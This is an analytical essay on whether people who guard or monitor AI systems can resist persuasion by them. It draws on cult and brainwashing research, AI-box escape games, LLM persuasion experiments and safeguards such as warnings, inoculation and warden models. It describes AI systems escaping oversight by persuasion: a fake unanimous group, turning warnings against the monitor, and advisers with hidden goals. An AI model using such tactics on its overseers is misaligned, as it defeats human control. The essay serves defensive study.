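Schein overstates the evidence from Solomon Asch's experiments in writing that a unanimous group of several people is virtually impossible to resist. Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and people went along with the actors about a third of the time. Roughly a quarter never did, and one dissenting voice greatly reduced conformity. The AI agent that invented online identities to press a software maintainer was trying to manufacture a unanimous group. One real colleague who says the request looks odd may help a gatekeeper resist that tactic more than a lot of determination would.

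Schein makes the most direct remark on persuasive skill in these records when he suggests that the Peking prison produced almost all the successful cases partly because its staff were more skilled and motivated. But Peking also had the most refined programme of group cells, while many prisoners elsewhere sat in solitary confinement or went through the study sessions as a daily ritual. Perhaps 50 Westerners in all received the full treatment, too few to separate the effect of the staff's skill from that of the programme.

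According to Schein, even in Peking a prisoner's attitudes changed only if he was both predisposed to change and subjected to a highly effective indoctrination regime. If that is right, greater skill helped persuaders with predisposed prisoners but not with the rest, which fits the claim that wariness reduces how much persuaders gain from skill. But this is one scholar's judgement about a few dozen people, and it is easy to find a predisposition in someone who has already converted.

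Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners who had been imprisoned in China and 15 Chinese intellectuals for *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1989, first published 1961). Anthony and Robbins (2004) point out in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* that the great majority of his Western subjects only complied under threat. Very few changed their convictions significantly, and the main examples were a missionary's daughter and a Jesuit priest. Lifton traced both cases partly to guilt and a lifelong habit of all-or-nothing commitment.

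### The dispute over brainwashing

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who often testified against cults in court, held that modern groups had improved on the prison methods and could create a bond more powerful than a gun to the head. Anthony and Robbins reply that Lifton's and Schein's findings contradict this, because the methods depended on imprisonment and worked on few people even with it. They and Barker conclude from the low joining rates that cults have no irresistible technique.

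The joining rates are decisive evidence against the claim that anyone who attends a workshop will succumb. The Harvard Crimson's *The Road Not Taken* quotes a former member who said that the church's only difficulty at Harvard and MIT was getting hold of students, who would then join as fast as anyone else. Barker's figures suggest that people in general did not join readily.

But Zablocki (2005), who defends the idea, replies to Anthony that groups brainwash people they have already converted, to keep them as members rather than to recruit them. On this view, the 90% who went home after the weekend are irrelevant because nobody had tried to brainwash them. Zablocki also separates whether the process exists from how common it is, and claims less than his critics sometimes suppose. Cult Education Institute's *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith* quotes him as saying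 that he aimed to show that the idea is testable, without claiming that the evidence already proves it. The sociologist David Bromley answered that even this version was too vague to test.

If Zablocki is right, joining rates undercount coercive persuasion, and surveys of members might too. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, note that Barker often met members of authoritarian groups who insisted that they felt freer than before. They report that she later interviewed a convicted terrorist who had been groomed to be a suicide bomber, and concluded that social pressures had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Kent and Lindquist think this may more or less settle whether brainwashing can restrict free will. That seems too strong, since this is a single case, and it came to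 Barker's attention because of how it ended.

The high departure rate is a problem for Zablocki's version too, because it concerns people who had joined. If the church had a powerful way of keeping members, it failed with most of them within two years. It could still have worked on the rest, but they may have been the keenest members anyway, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

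Neither side had very good evidence about life inside the groups. Barker complains that supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied heavily on former members whose families had paid someone to abduct them and argue them out of their faith. These former members condemned the groups much more harshly than those who had left on their own. Robbins, in *Constructing cultist mind control*, objects that critics judged the cults' methods from the outside but described the abductions sympathetically, from the rescuers' point of view. Kent and Lindquist mention that two prominent defenders of the brainwashing concept had themselves belonged to political cults, while two of its critics, Anthony and Robbins, had been involved with the movement around the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba.

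Anthony and Robbins's evidence on who converts may be the most useful part of their argument for a gatekeeper. They cite Robert Wuthnow's survey of the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1970s, which found that half of the people who knew about new religions, had liberal attitudes and were free of family and career ties had taken part in an Eastern religious group. Money worries and other personal troubles did little by themselves to make people join. If monitors differ this much, the choice of monitor could matter more than the persuader's skill, although willingness to join an Eastern religious group is a poor guide to who would open a connection.

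### Time and eloquence

Conversion looks more likely the longer people stay. Nine of the 104 guests in Galanter's study joined, but they were nearly a third of the 30 or so who stayed past the first weekend. Selection must explain some of this, because guests who disliked the lectures went home. Researchers would have to assign people at random to short or long stays to find out how much the extra days contributed, and no study of cult recruitment seems to have done so.

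Time alone clearly isn't enough, since Barker reports that a large majority of the first cohort of children born to Unification Church members have left the church, after far longer contact than any workshop guest had. Contact also has to continue for new beliefs to last. Several Americans who came out of Chinese prisons with communist sympathies wondered once they were home how they could have believed what they had professed. Schein thought a change lasted only if it fitted the person's other values and people at home supported it.

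The records suggest that months of contact matter mainly because they let attachments form and cut people off from anyone who would disagree. In the Peking prison, prisoners formed meaningful relationships with their cellmates more often than with the interrogators, whose job was to persuade them. An eloquent stranger has neither attachment nor isolation to draw on. But making someone fond of you is part of persuasive skill, and a brief experiment leaves little time for that, so a persuader who was only slightly better than another in a 14-minute chat might be much better over a year.

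Many people now spend that kind of time with chatbots. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion found little effect, but its chatbot mostly helped with everyday tasks and rarely mentioned the subject it was meant to persuade people about, so the trial didn't test a close relationship. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues published a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who chose to use it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence on it, though lonely people may have used it more. The researchers didn't test whether dependent users were easier to persuade.

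A person who monitors an AI system may spend longer with it than any of these people spent with their recruiters or captors, and may come to like it. The system would still lack a captor's control over a prisoner, because she can talk to her colleagues and goes home after her shift. A technician who works alone every night and learns about the state of the servers only from the system is less protected.

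## Role-played contests between an AI and its gatekeeper

In 2002 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a game that puts someone in almost exactly the technician's position. One person plays an AI confined to a computer and another plays its gatekeeper. They exchange text messages for two hours, and the gatekeeper wins by not letting the AI out. The gatekeeper isn't hungry, locked up or cut off from friends, so the AI player can use little besides words.

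Yudkowsky wrote in the email *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the point of the game was to prove some people wrong. At the time, they planned to keep a powerful AI isolated until it convinced them it was safe, and they couldn't imagine anything it might say that would change their minds against their will.

The AI player may lie, and may threaten or tempt the gatekeeper with anything inside the story, but can't make real threats or offer real bribes. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic and stepping out of character, but has to keep talking for the full two hours. After that the gatekeeper may leave, but the AI can still win while the gatekeeper stays. By default, the players keep the conversation secret.

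The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. One person playing the AI lost under this rule, but reported that the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had released nanobots that the AI had designed. Similarly, the technician could refuse all night to open the connection but still run a script that the system wrote for her.

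### Ten games and what was at stake

Yudkowsky won his first three games as the AI and lost the next two. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. Tuxedage, who wrote *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* on the online forum LessWrong, played the AI five times in 2013 and won twice. The table leaves out his first loss and his last win, for which the stakes are unclear.

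| AI player | Gatekeeper | What the gatekeeper stood to lose | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | AI |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | AI |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | AI |
| Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Gatekeeper |
| Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | AI |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | Gatekeeper |
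| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | Gatekeeper |

Shulman, who lost the third game, has argued that Yudkowsky couldn't have beaten a gatekeeper who had a meaningful motive outside the game to win, such as money or status. Shulman says he himself intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He attributes Yudkowsky's losses in the next two games to overconfidence.

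The results fit this argument. If Shulman counts as someone with little at stake, the AI won all four games against such gatekeepers and none of the four against the others. If stakes made no difference, the chance of that split would be 1 in 70. But this classification relies on how Shulman described his attitude after the results were known. If he is classified by the money he risked instead, the AI won all three games played for small sums and one of the five played for large ones. A split at least that favourable to Shulman's argument would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

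Four refusals are also too few to show that such people are safe. By the usual 95% standard, the AI's true success rate against them could be as high as 53%. One of the four, Alexei, says he came close to losing a couple of times, even though he had negotiated a rule change that let him decide the facts of the story. Another, the anonymous gatekeeper, thought they would have had a large chance of giving in if Tuxedage hadn't already published so much about his approach.

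Tuxedage's last win might be a counterexample. After the two losses, he raised his price to $3,000 per game plus another $3,000 if he won, and he later beat a second anonymous gatekeeper. He didn't state the stakes when he announced that win, but if the gatekeeper agreed to the full price, they gave in despite having thousands of dollars to lose.

If Shulman is right, the technician should be harder to persuade than most players, since losing her job would cost her far more than $750. A gatekeeper who loses money only by agreeing can also ignore the arguments, unlike people in the quiz experiment, who earned money for being right and so had to weigh each one.

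A real AI, however, could offer its gatekeeper real benefits. In the online discussion *ai box role plays*, one participant argues that an actual gatekeeper should be harder to convince than a role-player because the outcome matters. Another replies that an actual gatekeeper might open the box if that seemed to have better consequences, whereas a role-player who wants to win will ignore those consequences. Shulman grants that real incentives would work in both directions. The technician, for example, has to weigh the customer records against her job.

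### Gatekeepers who lost

Datawitch writes in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* that they were so sure of winning that the game seemed a waste of time. A housemate called Ra played the AI, and no money was at stake. After about four hours, Datawitch typed the phrase that released the AI, put their head down on the desk and stayed there until Ra knocked on the door.

McFadzean also gave in only after about four hours, according to Yudkowsky, and the anonymous gatekeeper who held out for $750 talked for five. These gatekeepers could have left after two hours and won, so the rule that they had to keep talking explains less than it seems to, at least in these games. Gatekeepers apparently find it hard to leave a conversation once they are absorbed in it, and a technician on a long shift could have the same trouble.

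SoundLogic had won every game as gatekeeper before losing to Tuxedage. This is a rare case of one wary listener facing several persuaders, and it suggests that persuasive skill made a difference, although one loss after several wins could also be luck. When readers asked about the decision later, SoundLogic no longer stood by it and described going through something like a phase of wanting to let the AI out, which would last long enough for a real gatekeeper to open a connection.

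### Secret transcripts and missing games

Yudkowsky kept his transcripts secret so that readers couldn't look at the winning argument and say that it wouldn't have convinced them. He has a point, because an AI player would have chosen a different argument for a different person. But secrecy stops anyone from checking whether the argument depended on the situation being a game. For example, a gatekeeper might give in so that other people take the dangers of AI more seriously, a reason the technician doesn't have. Other people read the logs of at least two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That makes outright faking less likely, but it doesn't explain why SoundLogic gave in.

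People have doubted the gatekeepers' commitment since the game began. After Yudkowsky's second win, the programmer Hal Finney asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and suggested questioning gatekeepers in public before they played. *AI-box experiment*, an article on RationalWiki, a site hostile to Yudkowsky, claims that he beat his followers and lost to outsiders. Five games are too few to distinguish that explanation from Shulman's.

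Players may also report surprising results more often than dull ones. One of Datawitch's readers had won as gatekeeper without reporting it, and wondered how many others had done the same. If players reported every AI win but only one gatekeeper win in five, an AI that won one game in six would appear to win half. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage published their losses, so their records may be complete, but people presumably heard of them because they sometimes won.

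Another reader offered to play gatekeeper at odds of ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000. An AI player with more than a 9% chance of success would profit on average by accepting. A series of such games, announced in advance, would test Shulman's argument much better than the existing games have.

A third reader compared the game to a prison, where inmates talk to guards every day and almost never talk their way out. The comparison is useful because guards have strong outside reasons to refuse. But most guards can't release a prisoner on their own, and some staff are persuaded to help. In 2015, two murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, using tools from a civilian employee they had befriended.

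### A crowd and a language model

In June 2025, the writer of a newsletter for Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, played a kind of gatekeeper for a month. The writer promised to try very hard to settle a market as "no" and invited the site's users to argue for "yes". A couple of hundred people traded on the outcome. The writer had put the chance of giving in at about 20%. Cat pictures and threats of bad ratings failed, but on the last day, about $4,000 in pledges to charity and one user's story about a bet with his son persuaded the writer to give in.

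Yudkowsky's rules would have banned those pledges, and it isn't clear that words alone would have worked. The writer also noticed that harder attempts at persuasion drew more effort from people on the other side, but a technician working alone has no such group arguing for refusal.

Of the experiments with real language models, the proposal game that Moore and colleagues ran with OpenAI's o3 may be the closest to the AI-box game. o3 succeeded 51% of the time, but its listeners earned a dollar for choosing the best option for themselves, and nobody told them to refuse. Its success rate is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a gatekeeper who loses a bonus by agreeing.

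### Could a much better persuader get through?

Human players have won some of these games, but the original dispute was about an AI far more persuasive than any human. One argument that such an AI is possible draws on the range of human persuaders. A cult leader, a politician and a salesperson each win over some people and leave most unmoved. If nearly everyone is susceptible to somebody, an AI that could imitate every persuader should be able to persuade nearly everyone. For example, if 20 persuaders could each move 5% of listeners, independently of the others, about 64% of listeners would be open to at least one of them. The total would be only 5% if all 20 appealed to the same suggestible people.

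So the argument works only if listeners differ in whom they find persuasive and the system can tell which persuader to imitate. The measured results give little support for either condition. Personal details about the listener barely helped the AI in the *Levers* experiments, and o3 rarely asked its listeners anything. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat every group of human experts, but seemingly by supplying more information, faster, rather than by combining the experts' styles. Trying one persona after another would probably also make a gatekeeper suspicious. Cult leaders depend on friendship, isolation and time, which a system can't get by copying their words.

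Yudkowsky also argues that when people can't think of anything that would convince them, this shows only that their search has failed. Suppose a gatekeeper thinks there is a 50% chance that a winning argument exists, and a 10% chance that she would think of it if it did. After failing to think of one, she should still believe there is about a 47% chance that one exists. Datawitch's misplaced certainty is consistent with this, as is the finding that political professionals are barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade.

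But the argument gives no reason to start at 50%, and AI players misjudge their chances too. Tuxedage estimated his chances at 90% and 85% before the two games for $750, and lost both. There could also be a winning argument that no persuader could find in time.

Sceptics reply that our ancestors gained from persuading others and lost when others talked them into bad decisions, so people should have evolved to be unusually good at both persuasion and resisting it. On this view, AI has much less room to surpass us in persuasion than in mathematics. AI's lead over debating champions shows that there was some room. After coaching, the debaters could tie with an AI that researchers had limited to human speed and message length, which is roughly what the sceptics would expect. But a real system needn't be slowed down, and people didn't evolve to resist an opponent that writes 300 words in a second.

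Another objection is that developers can't easily train a model to persuade. Software can check a proof, but testing whether an argument persuades someone requires a person, which is slow and expensive. Supporters of the idea answer that companies already have enormous numbers of chats, including some in which users say they have changed their minds. The *Levers* experiments showed that learning from earlier conversations can make at least some models more persuasive.

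AI models appear to have become better at persuading ordinary listeners since GPT-4o. One sceptic claims that their persuasion hasn't improved, because nobody can score it at scale. But in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief about twice as much as GPT-4o did, though the two models were tested on separate samples. Import AI (2025) also describes an experiment with about 9,000 people that found a positive correlation between a model's general capability and its persuasiveness.

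Feedback from gatekeepers would be much scarcer. If a change in training raised a model's success rate from 1% to 2%, a developer would need about 2,300 attempts with each version to detect the difference reliably, all on people who had prepared to refuse. Practice on ordinary users would help only if the skill carried over, and in the petition experiments, skill at changing opinions didn't clearly carry over even to winning signatures. So if a model becomes much better at getting past gatekeepers, the cause will probably be a general gain in ability, and its developer may not notice unless someone tests the model on people who are trying to refuse.

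## Trials of warnings and resistance training

A company can prepare the people who guard or monitor an AI system, even if it can't make the system less persuasive. It can warn them that the system will try to persuade them and rehearse the likely arguments with them. Researchers have tested both approaches for decades, though mostly on students and office workers rather than people who oversee AI.

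### Better judgement or more refusals

A monitor can mistakenly grant a harmful request or refuse a legitimate one. Training that made her refuse everything would eliminate the first mistake but leave the AI system useless. If a trial counts only how often people fall for a trick, researchers can't tell this kind of training from training that improves people's judgement.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two. Call the share of harmful requests that she refuses her hits, and the share of legitimate requests that she refuses her false alarms. Her ability to tell the requests apart is

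*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. If *d*′ is zero, she refuses harmful requests no more often than legitimate ones. Her general readiness to refuse, whatever the request, is called response bias.

The figures below are invented. They show a monitor before training and after two different courses.

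| Monitor | Harmful requests refused (%) | Legitimate requests refused (%) | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 20 | 1.37 |
| After a course that makes her suspicious | 85 | 37 | 1.37 |
| After a course that improves her judgement | 85 | 20 | 1.88 |

Both courses halve the share of harmful requests that she grants, but the first does it only by making her refuse more requests of every kind. If one request in a hundred is harmful, then out of a thousand requests she stops one or two more harmful ones after that course than before, and wrongly refuses about 170 more legitimate ones. That many wrong refusals would probably lead her employer to cancel the course.

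The technician guarding the internet connection has a simpler job, because her manager has already decided that she should refuse. Extra suspicion does her employer no harm unless the backup really is failing. So a course that is not worth giving to a monitor could still suit a gatekeeper like her.

### Warning people beforehand

Forewarning means telling listeners beforehand that someone will try to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the experiments on it. Across 17 of them, people who heard a warning were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than people who heard the same message without a warning. But in seven comparisons with people who heard no message, the warned listeners had still moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the persuader's position.

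Warnings worked much better when the subject mattered to the listener. Six experiments compared topics with immediate personal consequences, such as a new exam for current students, with topics that had few. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the consequences were immediate and had no detectable effect when there were few. Without two small experiments that found very large effects, the average reduction would still be roughly 0.6. A technician who could lose her job should therefore benefit from a warning more than most volunteers do.

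For a warning to work, the listener also needs to be able to think. In three experiments, an unrelated task between the warning and the message eliminated the warning's effect, presumably because people otherwise use that time to prepare objections. A technician who is dealing with two other alarms when an AI system messages her may get little help from a warning her manager gave last month.

In experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people moved *towards* the view they were about to hear, by 0.37 standard deviations on average. They moved further if the researchers said the speaker was an expert or the message was very persuasive. Wood and Quinn think people agreed early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message, and on topics that mattered to them, people moved away from the view. Still, a training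 course that dwells on how well AI systems argue could conceivably make some gatekeepers more inclined to give in.

Once people had heard the message, its reputation made no difference to how well the warning protected them. The experimenters varied what they said about the message, not how good it was, so this result isn't evidence about persuasive skill.

### McGuire's vaccine

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build resistance to persuasion as they do to a virus, by being exposed to a weakened form of it first. He tested this with beliefs that nearly everyone held and few had needed to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read a passage that raised a couple of arguments against the belief and refuted them. Others read only arguments in its favour. Two days later they all read a full-strength attack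 on the belief.

Among students who read an attack on a belief without preparation, agreement with the belief fell to about 6.6 on a 15-point scale, compared with 12.6 for students who read no attack. Students who had first read supporting arguments did hardly better, at 7.4, but those who had first read refutations of weak attacks scored 10.3. McGuire proposed that people learn from the weak attack that their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to defend it, and learn from the refutation how to do so.

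If the technician has always accepted the rule and never had to defend it, it resembles the beliefs McGuire studied. She may have no answer ready for the system's argument that the rule was meant for other situations. A manager could inoculate her by raising that argument first and explaining why the rule also covers emergencies.

John Banas and Stephen Rains's 2010 meta-analysis found that inoculation made people about 0.43 standard deviations more resistant than no preparation did. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), which proposes teaching people about AI in this way, reports that the meta-analysis also found protection against arguments the training hadn't mentioned. This matters because an AI system may use a different argument from the one people were trained on, and it can produce dozens in a minute. But most of these experiments used one prepared attack, which couldn't adapt when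 people resisted it.

Later researchers have tried to inoculate people against techniques instead of particular arguments. In the online game Bad News, the player builds a following by spreading misinformation and learns six tricks, such as impersonating people and discrediting opponents. Players then rate how reliable social media posts or headlines seem. In a randomised trial reported in *Good News about Bad News*, Melisa Basol and colleagues found a fairly large benefit of 0.60 standard deviations.

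The protection fades without practice. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* mentions effects that lasted up to 13 weeks when players got regular reminders. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory*, a five-day game helped people recognise misinformation, but the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up. The effect of a shorter lesson in the same project lasted at least a week. A gatekeeper might wait years for the one conversation that matters, so she would need refresher courses throughout.

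### A dispute about suspicion

Most early trials of the game Bad News reported mainly that players rated false headlines lower, which players who had become suspicious of everything would also do. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed the data with signal detection methods and concluded that the game mostly made people more suspicious.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) lists the results trial by trial. In the data from Basol's randomised trial, players' ability to tell true headlines from false ones improved by only 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance, while their tendency to rate everything as unreliable rose by 0.47. Most of the apparent benefit was therefore extra suspicion.

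One study stood out, with judgement improving by 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 Indian participants. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in reverse order. Before the game, a true headline got a higher rating than a false one about 73% of the time (counting ties as half), and afterwards about 72%. Their trial was too small to detect a slight improvement, but it should have detected one as large as the original study's.

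Supporters of inoculation then replied with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025), Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved judgement without making people more suspicious in general.

Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, takes the 33 experiments as real evidence that inoculation works but points out that they all came from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more experiments like them doesn't remove it. Stafford also cites an independent trial in which scepticism rose but judgement did not improve. Inoculation may well help people spot the tricks it teaches, but this helps a monitor only if a persuader uses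 those tricks and honest requests don't contain them.

These trials also used headlines, so no participant had to keep refusing someone who read their objections and replied to them.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

Many people expect to resist persuasion without any training. Brad Sagarin and colleagues tried to correct that confidence in three experiments, published in 2002, on advertisements with authority figures. Some figures were real experts on the product, and others were not, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. A short lesson taught students to tell the two apart. In the first experiment, the lesson made advertisements with fake experts less persuasive and those with real experts more persuasive, which suggests that the students became better judges and not just more suspicious. In the second, the resistance lasted beyond the session and carried over to new advertisements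 outside the laboratory.

In the third experiment, the researchers told some students that advertisements like these could fool them. They asked others how convincing they found an advertisement, then showed them they had been fooled by pointing out that its expert was a fake. The lesson worked best with the students who had seen themselves taken in. Most people agree that advertising fools the public, but they tend to think it doesn't fool them.

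This suggests a way to train gatekeepers. A manager could have someone talk the technician into opening a harmless test connection, then show her how it happened. The quiz takers who saw through one of Claude's false arguments also became warier of Claude, although they hadn't been fooled.

### Phishing tests at work

Employers already do something similar on a huge scale by sending staff imitation phishing emails, which try to get people to click a harmful link or type in a password. Anyone who clicks sees a page that explains the mistake. This shows them that they personally can be fooled, so based on Sagarin's result, we would expect a sizeable benefit.

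The two largest trials found very little benefit from training. Daniele Lain and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2022) followed 14,733 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who were sent to a voluntary training page after clicking on an imitation phishing email did not become more resistant, and may have become slightly more likely to click again. Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten imitation phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Trained employees fell for them only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no detectable difference.

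Inattention probably explains much of this. Most employees in San Diego closed the training page within a minute. They were in the middle of a working day, whereas Sagarin's students had nothing else to do. Employees who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on later phishing emails, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway. The phishing results are a good guide to what happens when an employer relies on an online course alone. They may be too pessimistic about a gatekeeper, whose employer could give her an hour of proper training and make sure she attended.

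The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. In San Diego, about 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. All the staff had had some kind of security training, yet the odds of a click were about 24 times higher for the holiday email. This difference doesn't measure persuasive skill alone, because employees have good reasons to read about their holidays. But an attacker still gains a lot by learning which stories work on trained staff. Over half of the employees clicked at least once during the eight months.

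### Labels and warnings for chatbots

The simplest proposal for dealing with AI persuasion is to label it. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to a machine.

Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make people more resistant to it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference even though nearly everyone believed them. Earlier results were more mixed. The research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) includes an experiment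 in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an AI label with a disclosure of the chatbot's aim. In their study, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a version of GPT-5.6 that argued for it, following the most effective instructions from the *Levers* experiments. A third of the participants saw no notice, a third saw a prominent AI label, and the rest saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide that aim.

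| Notice | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot; at least 98% knew even without one. Disclosing the instructions roughly halved the persuasion. Participants who received this disclosure reported arguing back more, which people may otherwise do less with an AI than with another person. They also stayed slightly longer than the others, so they weren't protecting themselves by leaving.

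A system pursuing its own aims has no such instructions for anyone to disclose, but a general warning also seems to work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 59%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the AI would argue for gave no detectable extra protection.

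The reduction was modest in points. Opinions in the unwarned groups moved by about 8 points on average, and some of that movement may not have been due to persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. But participants were randomly assigned, so the difference between the warned and unwarned groups is still trustworthy.

Expecting persuasion from the start may do more good than noticing it along the way, which didn't protect people in the eight-week chatbot trial.

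Neither experiment can show whether warnings improve judgement, because the chatbots always argued for one side. A participant who discounted every argument by half, good or bad, would have produced the same results. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is mildly reassuring, but a questionnaire about trust doesn't measure whether people accept sound arguments. Measuring *d*′ would require some of the warned participants to talk to a chatbot that deserved to be believed.

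The technician already expects the system to try to persuade her. These trials are therefore best read as a rough guide to how much less the same conversation would change her opinions than an ordinary volunteer's, and they don't measure the additional effect of her rule.

### Playing the part of a language model

A longer lesson might do more than a paragraph of warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which the player plays a language model in training. Players predict the next word of a sentence, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that people would rate most highly. They also write persuasive messages and see how a model can use emotion and personal details.

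The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. The players had 42% lower odds of complying with the chatbot than the people who watched the video. In the malicious scenario, 32.4% of the video group agreed to pay, and 42% lower odds would mean about 22%. The evidence is weak, with a *p*-value of 0.045 and a 95% interval of 4% to 65% for the reduction in odds.

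The amounts paid hint that players judged the requests better than video watchers did. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43.18 against $60.82). But only about 15 video watchers can have paid the malicious chatbot, and the people who paid after playing the game may differ from those who paid after the video. Players were also less likely to agree in each of the three scenarios, including the charity one, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may build general resistance. Participants also knew the payments were imaginary, which is a serious weakness in a study of whether people hand over money.

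It isn't clear why the game worked, if it did. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their knowledge of AI, but those scores didn't predict who resisted. This fits the earlier finding that experts in a subject were no harder to mislead about it.

Fan and colleagues took the malicious scenario from OpenAI's contests between AI models. GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time in those contests, compared with 32.4% against the people who had watched the video. The setups differed, but the gap suggests that a model in the victim's role can be a poor substitute for a person.

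### Protection against a better persuader

None of these trials tested both a weak and a strong persuader on warned and unwarned listeners. The warning experiments come closest, because people were much easier to persuade on some topics than on others. Orchinik and Rand found no sign that the percentage by which warnings reduced persuasion varied between topics, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found a reduction on both the easier and the harder half of their issues. If a warning halves every persuader's effect, it also halves a better persuader's advantage. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved opinion 9.2 points further than unprepared crowd workers did, and such a warning would shrink that gap to about 4.6 points.

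That would support the claim that wariness lowers the return to skill, at least for opinions. But a topic on which people are easy to persuade isn't the same as a skilled persuader, and the estimates for single topics were imprecise. Halving an average shift in opinion also might not halve the chance that a gatekeeper gives in.

The chatbots in these experiments were also at a disadvantage because they didn't know about the warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made sure of this by keeping the notices off the chatbot's server. An AI system inside a company might well be able to read the training material, as Hanns Scharff read captured manuals on resisting interrogation. It could then start by agreeing with the warning, telling the technician that she is right to be suspicious and should check the log herself.

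Suppose a better persuader makes its harmful requests look more like legitimate ones, and this lowers *d*′ by 1 for all the invented monitors. The untrained monitor would then refuse 32% of harmful requests instead of 70%. Both trained monitors would refuse 51% instead of 85%, which is still better than the untrained monitor, but worse than she did against the old persuader. In practice, how far *d*′ falls depends on what the training taught the monitors to look for. It is easy to teach people to recognise clumsy flattery and obvious pressure, but a more skilled persuader would leave those out first.

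## Trials of safeguards built into the monitor's job

Training helps a monitor only if she notices what it taught her to look for. Her employer can also change the job itself, so that a persuasive message does less damage even if she believes it. For example, a second AI model could read the conversation and warn her, or opening the connection could require two people. Researchers have tested a few such changes against persuasive AI. The evidence for others comes from firms, prisons and hospitals.

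### A second model that warns the user

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", an AI model that reads a person's conversation with an AI adviser and sends the person private warnings. It can't block the adviser's messages or see the adviser's private reasoning. With an adviser's help, each of 120 participants chose a job candidate, a business plan and an investment fund, and decided which folders a coding assistant could open. The adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees, in two of these four decisions, picked at random, and was honest in the other two. Participants had a warden either for all four decisions or for none.

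Advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The drop was between 38 and 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but only 19 points for hiring, where it could be due to chance. The figures for individual decisions are rough because each is based on only about 30 dishonest conversations with a warden and 30 without.

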